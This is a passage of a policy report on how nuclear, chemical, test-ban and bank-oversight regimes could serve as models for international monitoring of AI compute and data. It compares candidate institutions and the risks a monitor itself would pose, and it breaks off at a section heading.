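The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration with each plant's records, measure the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and try to notice if that much goes missing.

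Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s while International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to some places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had inspection agreements in force, and 144 of them had also accepted the protocol.

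The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) decide which sites to offer the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspection, and the agency chooses a few of those. Inspectors have no access to the five countries' weapons sites. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in these countries had stayed in peaceful use.

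Many governments consider this unjust. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspectors, and the other four nuclear powers later made their own offers. India never joined the treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

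The usual defence is that inspectors are checking for material going into bombs, which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states may lawfully build. An inspector who proved that France had moved plutonium from its military stockpile into a warhead would have found no violation. In return, the other members also got help with civilian nuclear power, some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

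That promise looks weak today. The treaty's members ended their 2026 review conference in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the war in Iran and the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on text faulting Iran. Iran rejected that text and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

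Those sites were under IAEA inspection when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Inspections in Iran then stopped completely, as the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that September. He had just signed an agreement on resuming them, but later that year the *U.S. Statement* to the board accused Iran of still refusing access and of withholding reports on its uranium for more than five months. The agency could report this, but it could not protect the sites or make Iran readmit its inspectors. A government considering whether to declare its data centers might reasonably fear giving an enemy a list of targets.

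The defence of unequal nuclear inspections applies poorly to AI, because a monitor most needs to inspect the largest holders of compute. Based on the country figures in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), about 82 percent of the world's AI compute would be exempt from full inspection if the United States and China could choose which sites to open.

Nuclear inspection methods don't transfer well to AI. Inspectors mainly check that nuclear material hasn't left its declared place or use, but people can use AI chips to do harm without moving them out of the building. Developers can also do more with the same chips every year, while 8 kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now.

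### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. None of them may keep chemical weapons, so there is no privileged group like the five nuclear powers. The convention sorts the chemicals it regulates into three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin, which have almost no other use. A country may keep at most a tonne in total, for purposes such as research.
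- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals. A plant making over 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year is open to inspection whether it is in Texas or Shandong. Managers can protect trade secrets, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. The American chemical industry helped negotiate these terms and lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that companies may accept foreign inspectors if the rules are predictable and also apply to their competitors.

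The United States then weakened this equality with a 1998 domestic law. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-country Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member is known to have requested one in the more than 29 years since the convention took effect.

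Accusing another state and demanding an inspection is risky. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand in return. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but only asked the OPCW to test samples collected in England. Ukraine has also avoided demanding an inspection of Russia. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* describes its request for an investigation into battlefield attacks, which is a separate process.

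Syria shows what can happen when no country requests a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest inspection power. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors suspected for years that its declaration was incomplete. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The inspectors made much more progress after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In January, after security problems had delayed the trip, they visited a base holding undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). In May, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets.

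Chemical weapons inspection is the best precedent for inspecting private AI companies by the same rules everywhere. But a chemical inspector can swab a pipe, and a laboratory can often identify a nerve agent from the traces. AI chips retain no such traces of earlier work, so an inspector would need the operator's records.

### Nuclear explosions

The monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs continuously, whether or not anyone has made an accusation. Its 337 planned facilities, most of them now working, include instruments that measure tremors, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, and every country that has signed the treaty can use it.

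The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had less than a tenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but seismic stations on several continents recorded it at once. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that had probably leaked from the test.

The sensors monitor every country in the same way, but the treaty has never taken effect because the United States, China and several others haven't ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, its organisation can't send inspectors to the site of a suspected test, and even then 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to approve each visit.

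A host country can also interrupt the data. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed several people and released radiation. Within days, a few Russian stations that could have sampled the air stopped transmitting. The network had already recorded the blast, and the outage also attracted attention.

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that caused it, but a training run sends no comparable signal abroad. Apart from satellites, most sensors for monitoring AI would have to sit on power lines or inside data centers, where the host government could switch them off.

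### Large banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It created the list after the 2008 financial crisis. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the list of November 25, 2026 has 29 banks, all of which were on the 2025 list. Eleven are European (counting Britain and Switzerland), eight American, five Chinese, three Japanese and two Canadian. All five Chinese banks are state-owned but go through the same scoring as JPMorgan Chase.

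Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the formula. It uses 13 indicators in five categories: size, cross-border business, links with other financial companies, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. The score for an indicator is the bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percent (basis points):

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all sampled banks) × 10,000

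Each category's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores. The committee caps the score for the category that measures how hard a bank is to replace at 500 points, so that banks that dominate payments or the safekeeping of other people's assets don't score too high overall.

Suppose a bank has 3 percent of the total for size, 2 percent for cross-border business, 1 percent each for links and complexity, and 10 percent for being hard to replace. Its category scores are 300, 200, 100, 100 and 500 (capped from 1,000), which average 240. This is above the cut-off of 130, so the bank is on the list.

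The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* divides the listed banks into bands of 100 points, and banks in higher bands must hold more extra capital. A bank scoring 130 to 229 must hold extra capital worth 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The example bank, at 240, must hold 1.5 percent. No bank is in the highest band, which requires 3.5 percent, and only JPMorgan is in the band below it. Listed banks must also plan for their own failure and face stricter supervision, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

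The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors can adjust the result in exceptional cases, but they may not consider how well a bank's home country handles failing banks. A supervisor needs stronger evidence to seek a lower burden for a bank from its own country than to seek a higher one, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. An AI monitor could adopt this safeguard, since governments would be tempted to protect their own companies and accuse those of their rivals.

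The FSB has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. National supervisors examine the banks' books, and the banks publish their 13 figures. National authorities also decide how to apply the rules. The United States uses the same 130-point test in its regulations, but in March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changing the formula it uses to set American banks' extra capital. China won a concession that gave its banks until 2025 to meet a related rule on how much loss a bank must be able to absorb. The rule applied to most other banks from 2019.

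Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks, but it still collapsed in 2023 and had to merge with UBS. Some banks have also lowered their scores by shrinking their business shortly before the reporting date, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. If compute were counted only at year-end, a holder could similarly lower its total by selling or transferring chips in December.

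The main difference from AI is that banks in every major economy already keep audited accounts and report to supervisors, while no equivalent accounts exist for compute. The list also covers only commercial banks, so it offers no precedent for scoring an army or an intelligence agency.

### What a bank-style score would do to compute

The same formula can turn Epoch AI's estimates of compute ownership for the end of 2025 into scores. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, so it would score about 2,500. All Chinese companies together would score just over 500.

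The table also includes scores for AI developers, based on the compute they used. The denominator for the ownership scores is the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. For the use scores, it is 16 million, Epoch AI's main estimate of the number running.

| Holder | Score by ownership | Score by use |
|---|---|---|
| Google (use: Google DeepMind) | 2,500 | 990 |
| Meta (use: Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 1,150 | 625 |
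| SpaceX (use: SpaceXAI) | 275 | 390 |
| OpenAI | about 0 | 1,090 |
| Anthropic | about 0 | 740 |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 500 | no comparable estimate |

At the banks' cut-off score of 130, a company would need about 260,000 H100-equivalents to be on the list. At most three or four Chinese companies could own that many, even if they held nearly all of China's official total. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips would raise China's combined score to about 850. The five American hyperscalers together would score 7,100.

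A neutral size test would therefore apply mainly to American companies, which would make the politics harder than for banks. The US government accepts a bank list on which 8 of 29 names are American, but it might well reject a compute list on which most names were American.

The choice of indicator matters as much as the cut-off. The Basel Committee combines several indicators partly to avoid depending on one flawed measure. A compute score could average ownership and use for the same reason. OpenAI, which owns almost no chips, would then score about 545.

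Scoring by share would keep the monitor's workload manageable. All the scores add up to 10,000, so at most 76 holders could reach 130, however much compute the world had. But if the world's stock grew eightfold, a company could own 2 million H100-equivalents and stay off the list, so a monitor would also need a fixed threshold.

### The Uppsala design

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes combining inspections like those for chemical weapons with a monitoring network like the one for the nuclear test ban. It draws on an arms control database from Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

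States in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Only 4.9 percent of the mechanisms in two-party treaties used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 47.4 percent in treaties with more members. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

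The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. It would combine three elements:

- A global network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked.
- Certain anomalies in the data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another.

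Suppose a data center in Malaysia has declared 20,000 H100-equivalents, but grid data show it drawing enough power for 60,000. The chemical convention's rules would require some government to accuse Malaysia, and risk a quarrel with it, before inspectors could go, whereas the Uppsala design would send them without an accusation.

The treaty data support an international inspectorate better than they support automatic triggers. They show what kinds of inspection governments have accepted, which is evidence of what they might accept again. None of the four systems automatically sends inspectors into a country when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The test-ban network comes closest, but its members decide by vote whether to inspect.

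The triggers would also produce false alarms. A factory may draw more power because it bought new machines, and a cloud company's traffic may jump because a customer released a popular app. If the inspectorate set the trigger low, it would spend its time inspecting operators that had done nothing wrong. If it published the exact level, a dishonest operator could stay just below it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same computing cluster can train a medical model or build cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to check what was in the building and also judge how dangerous the AI system was. AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, much faster than chemical weapons do, so inspection procedures would have to keep up.

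Hiring inspectors would also be hard. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, far less than a large data center costs, but governments might be reluctant to pay inspectors more than ministers.

With automatic triggers, no one would have to accuse the host, but inspectors would still need its consent. In 1993 the IAEA itself demanded access to two suspicious sites in North Korea, after its own measurements had contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty, and the inspectors didn't get access to the two sites.

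## Which institutions could do the monitoring, and would the great powers accept them?

No existing institution can inspect the largest holders of compute and data in both the United States and China. National regulators have the strongest powers, but mostly over companies that do business in their own countries. International bodies have many members but no inspectors. Several groups of governments discussed stronger international oversight in late 2026, but neither the United States nor China has offered to open its data centers to foreign inspectors.

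Five tests help to compare the candidates:

- **Access:** can its staff enter sites and demand records?
- **Skill:** can they work out what a data center contains and what it is doing?
- **Reach:** does it cover both the United States and China, which have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute on their soil?
- **States:** does it have authority over governments and armed forces as well as companies?
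- **Data:** does it cover data as well as compute?

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research each year. They may not tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their remit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting. Its first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

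Neither body can enter buildings or demand documents. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with China in favor.

The panel could still help by writing a standard method for counting compute. The UN's climate panel wrote the methods that governments use to calculate and report their emissions, although it doesn't inspect power stations. A standard for compute could set out how to convert different chips into one unit, and whether a rented cluster counts towards its owner or its user. This would make it easier for governments to publish comparable figures.

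A new UN-linked body could pass all five tests on paper, because its founders would choose its powers. There are three main ways to create one:

- The General Assembly could vote for it. This would be the quickest way, but the Assembly can't oblige a country to admit inspectors.
- Governments could sign a treaty, which would bind only the countries that joined.
- The Security Council could order every country to cooperate, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

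All three therefore depend on American and Chinese consent. A registry of new chips would also need records from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing opposes its participation in UN agencies. Despite the same obstacle, the nuclear inspectors still inspect Taiwan's nuclear material, under arrangements that involve the United States.

### The safety institutes and China's new organisation

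Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched a network of these institutes. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network has more relevant technical skill than any other international group, because some of its institutes test leading models before release. But they mostly depend on developers to hand the models over. Tests can show that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not how many chips its developer has. China is not a member, though the American institute has tested Chinese models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek's. The network would be best placed to run the capability tests that could supplement a compute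 threshold.

China has proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More countries joined later. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, in a decision published by 北京日报 (Beijing Daily, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

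The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so China needs only two partners to start. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, sees a problem in combining this low threshold with the voting rules. Two-thirds of the members must be present, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With three members, China and one other country could therefore decide for the whole organisation. With 38, it would take at least 18 votes.

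WAICO, China's initiative for global AI cooperation, has no plans to inspect anyone. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's three priorities: building AI skills in developing countries, matching technology suppliers with buyers, and supporting the UN's work. Any country can join, but the United States has not.

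The Shanghai-based organization's members could still declare their compute to each other. They include Malaysia and Indonesia, so the declarations could cover some of the chips that Chinese developers rent in Southeast Asia. But a Malaysian official who reported on a Chinese company's rented cluster would be sending the report to Shanghai, and the US government would be unlikely to trust the resulting declarations.

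### Regulators acting at home

Domestic regulators can already compel companies to answer questions. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the deals between cloud companies and AI developers. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its staff learned that some contracts required developers to spend part of the investment they received on the investor's cloud services.

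The same power covers annual reports, so the FTC could ask the largest American owners for a yearly count of their chips and main customers without a new law from Congress. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might see only totals. China's competition authority can question American companies too. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law.

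Data-protection authorities are the best existing candidates for monitoring the accumulation of data. European authorities can demand records, enter a company's premises and investigate public bodies such as hospitals. They can't investigate national security work under the GDPR, and the TikTok case showed how much they depend on honest answers. The United States has no general federal data-protection authority, so American data holders face such scrutiny mainly in Europe and from individual US states.

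Export authorities know the most about chips that cross borders. American officials also visit some Chinese buyers, with the consent of China's commerce ministry, to check that exported goods are where they should be. If they can't complete a check, they can put the buyer on an "unverified list", which makes it harder for the buyer to import American goods. In August 2023 the Commerce Department took 27 Chinese organisations off the list after successful checks.

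These visits are the best evidence that Beijing might accept some inspection of compute. Chinese officials let Americans onto company premises because Chinese companies had something to gain. But the visits cover only particular exported goods, the Chinese government can refuse them, and American companies face no Chinese equivalent. The visits also can't provide any information about the growing number of chips Huawei makes in China.

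Foreign governments have reason to be wary of giving an export authority a larger role, because it could punish customers whose answers it dislikes by cutting off their access to a product. In June, the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cut off the company's customers in Europe. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament in August that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision that Europe had no say in and no means of appealing.

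### The United States and China watching each other

The two governments could agree to monitor each other from outside. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and relied on satellites and other national technical means to check compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide missiles from them. They also set up a joint commission where either could raise suspicions in private.

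A version for AI might work like this:

1. Each government gives the other a list of its data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents, including military ones.
2. Neither covers or disguises the cooling equipment and substations that satellites use to recognise a site.
3. If one side sees a large site missing from the list, it asks a joint commission for an explanation.
4. Both sides update their lists every six months.

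Under this arrangement, nobody would have to admit foreign inspectors. It would also cover armies and intelligence agencies, which most regulators have no authority over. However, satellites would miss many smaller sites, the lists couldn't prove what the chips were being used for, and the arrangement wouldn't cover data at all.

China might think it was giving up more, because outsiders already know far more about American data centers than about Chinese ones. The agreement would also need to cover chips that each country's companies use abroad, or a Chinese developer's cluster in Malaysia would appear on neither list.

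The United States and China have reached narrow agreements on AI before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise didn't require either side to reveal secrets, so it is weak evidence that they would exchange lists of data centers.

Other countries would learn nothing from the lists unless the two governments chose to share them. Independent researchers, such as Epoch AI, can still publish what they find without any government's permission, but they can't demand records, and they know little about Chinese sites or military compute.

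### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Reach | States | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | Strong on research, no inspectors | Open to both, but Washington opposed the panel | Only what governments volunteer | Can discuss it |
| New UN-linked body | Depends on its treaty | Would have to recruit | Only if both join | Yes, if members agree | Possible, but hard to check |
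| Network of safety institutes | Models that developers provide | Strong | United States only | No | No |
| WAICO | None planned | Unproven | China only | Only what members volunteer | No monitoring planned |
| Competition authorities | Company records | Strong on contracts | Companies active in their markets | Very little | Yes, in companies |
| Data-protection authorities | Company records and premises | Strong on data, weak on chips | Strongest in Europe | Civilian bodies, rarely intelligence agencies | Yes |
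| Export authorities | Licence records and some visits | Strong on chips | Mainly exports and foreign buyers | Very little | Some cross-border sales |
| US-China arrangement | From outside | Strong | Both | Yes | No |
| Independent researchers | Public records and images | Strong | Both, but weaker on China | Very little | Very little |

No option in the table passes every test today. The US-China arrangement does best on reach and on covering states, while data-protection authorities do best on covering data, so compute and data need different institutions, at least at first. For compute, domestic regulators could collect detailed records from companies while the US and Chinese governments used satellites to check each other's largest sites. Only a new international body could combine these records and checks and share the results with everyone else.

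### What governments asked for in late 2026

In September a group of leaders asked UN members to "explore" a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of ability. They also wanted companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The version of the statement in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 20 countries and the European Commission. The version the Dutch government published a day later, on September 22, lists 21 countries.

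Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Countries other than the United States and China have only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, so the signatories could apply their own rules to less than a fifth of it.

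On September 23 France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for international standards and for secure channels for companies and governments to report safety incidents quickly. He said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026).

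Neither accident reporting nor a ban on AI-designed weapons would involve counting chips. A company could report every accident promptly without disclosing how much compute it has. A weapons ban would require checks on what models can do and who uses them for biology, which might take inspectors to some data centers but would not create a general register of chips.

Some of the countries missing in September joined the next initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including France, and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, but lists nine companies.

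The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch text adds verification. Neither text defines what officials would verify or creates a body to verify it.

The signatories promised a shared framework for testing models, a public collection of evaluation results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to keep the ability to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who report serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Amazon, Meta and Google, the largest owner of AI compute, are on neither list.

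The reporting channels for employees come closest to monitoring holdings. An engineer could use them to report a secret cluster if he had reasonable grounds to think it posed a systemic risk. A cluster might not qualify just because it was undeclared, since no signatory promised to declare clusters.

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) notes that his successor takes office in the New Year, so someone else will have to meet the deadline. The article, from the news agency AFP, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

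The Barbados summit also discussed compute directly, but as something poorer countries lack. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a proposal for regional pools of AI chips shared by several countries. A pool's operators would have to record who used it, and they could ask each country to declare its existing chips before joining. That would produce a small register in places where few large holders operate.

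Guterres came closest to addressing accumulation the next day, when he told the Security Council he was worried about the concentration of power in a few countries and companies. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted the companies that build AI to be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. But his specific requests were for common standards for advanced AI systems and shared methods for evaluating their risks.

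None of these initiatives would require a state or company to declare its compute or databases. The September call and the Paris text are about models, and Barbados added access to chips. A model-testing body could use compute thresholds to decide which developers to test, as the European Union does, but it would have no reason to count the chips of a cloud company that trained no models or to ask what records an intelligence agency held.

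### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The American position is the more openly hostile. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not "stifle growth" in the industry. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the administration rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

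The vote against the scientific panel, which only summarises research, suggests that these statements leave no room for a register of chips, although a register would not control anything. Export rules also suit Washington better than a register, because they give it information on Chinese customers without exposing its own largest companies. In September, Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety.

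The Trump administration accepts verification for some purposes. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons is therefore closer to American policy than a compute register.

China's official position sounds more favorable. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international institution for AI within the UN. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which plainly covers American chip controls. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

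China risks little by supporting a UN institution while the United States refuses to join one. A better test of its willingness to be monitored would be whether it declared its own large data centers and then asked WAICO's other members to do the same. None of WAICO's stated priorities suggests such a plan, and a government that stresses sovereignty may object to inspectors as strongly as one that stresses growth. But China does admit international inspectors to its chemical plants, so it doesn't treat sovereignty as an absolute bar to inspection.

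In return for accepting monitoring, the United States would gain most from learning about Chinese military compute and smuggled chips, while China would want fewer restrictions on buying chips. The two governments could strike a bargain that let American suppliers sell more to Chinese companies that declared their clusters and allowed visits, much as the unverified list works now. People who want to keep China behind would oppose it.

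British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 includes all six major countries that did not sign in September. It has no inspectors and makes decisions by consensus, so the United States could block a binding plan. But G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which publishes the bank list, at their London summit in 2009.

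Burnham could propose an equally modest step for compute, a yearly list of the largest owners and users based on figures each government collects at home. It would need no treaty or foreign inspectors. As with a bank-style score, most of the names would be American, and an administration that wants to stay ahead might see the list as the first step towards a limit. His public plan is for an AI agreement in general, so it may not include such a list.

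### What could start without them

Many governments other than the two great powers worry about both dangerous AI and relying on foreign AI. The Dutch prime minister, for example, signed the September call, and NL Digital Government describes a national AI strategy that aims to reduce dependence on other countries while seeking international agreements on risk. Governments can also join more than one initiative, as Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa did by signing both the September call and the WAICO agreement.

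These governments could start by registering the large data centers within their borders. Countries other than the United States and China had roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents if their 18 percent share applies to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If registration were required only for sites with at least 10,000, the register would contain at most about 360 sites. Each operator would declare its chips, owner and largest customers, whether it was Amazon in Ireland, a Chinese company in Malaysia or a state fund in Abu Dhabi.

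Such a register would leave out most of the world's compute, but it would still show how much American and Chinese companies use abroad and let officials practise checking declarations against electricity use. Companies might threaten to build elsewhere, but a yearly form would cost little compared with a new data center. The US government's complaints about European digital rules suggest it might object even to a neutral form.

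The European Union could use access to its customers to monitor compute outside its borders. It could extend its reporting duty for large models to cover all the compute a developer used during the year, wherever the chips were. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to declare capacity that is mostly in the United States. Changing European law would take time, but the Paris signatories could publish these totals voluntarily in the meantime.

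Some middle powers also host suppliers that chip makers can't easily replace, such as ASML in the Netherlands and the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. If South Korea collected figures on memory sales, a monitor could use them to check the AI chip counts that manufacturers reported. The check would be rough, since chips contain different amounts of memory, and it would miss memory made in China. South Korea isn't on the published September list or the Paris ones, so someone would have to persuade it first.

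A coalition could begin monitoring data by tracking what its members' agencies demand from companies and buy from brokers. In December 2022 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), including the United States, agreed on principles for how police and intelligence agencies obtain personal data from companies. The principles include independent oversight and some public reporting. Governments could build on them by reporting each year, in the same format, how many demands they made, how many people those demands covered and which kinds of records they bought from brokers. The reports would not cover intercepted messages, and China is not an OECD member, but Canadians and Germans could compare their governments' agencies on equal terms for the first time.

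## Who would keep the monitor in check?

A body that could monitor every large data center would itself be powerful. It would know where most of the world's AI chips are and who rents them, and under some proposals it could switch them off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can use compute to make AI safer, but concedes that the same tools could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

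The monitor could leak secrets. Governments or the companies it watches could capture it. Its rules could shield the largest holders from competition.

### Leaks

Inspectors who check how a developer uses its chips could learn its training methods, which some developers share with only a few employees. Cloud customers keep confidential data in the same data centers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a central store of records on chip use would attract thieves.

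Fear of leaks also led American drug companies to oppose the inspection system for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how they lobbied against it in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets. States have historically cared even more about military secrets, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

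One possible answer is the information barrier used in nuclear arms control. A sealed instrument measures the radiation from a warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host worries that the instrument records secrets, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show green. The two sides can therefore build several copies together, pick one at random for the inspection and take others apart to look for tampering. An AI version might report only whether a data center had obeyed the rules, a result that Sastry and colleagues describe as a single bit of information.

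The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No arms treaty has yet relied on one to check a warhead, and the AI version is even further from use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible but that physical inspections could often replace them. Using inspections could let an agreement start sooner, but inspectors would see more than they would with the ideal tools.

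Inspectors can also be spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, governments lent experts to the UN commission disarming Iraq. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on its teams. The Security Council replaced the commission that December with one whose inspectors were UN employees. By then Iraq had shut inspectors out, and they did not return until November 2002.

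### Money from the companies

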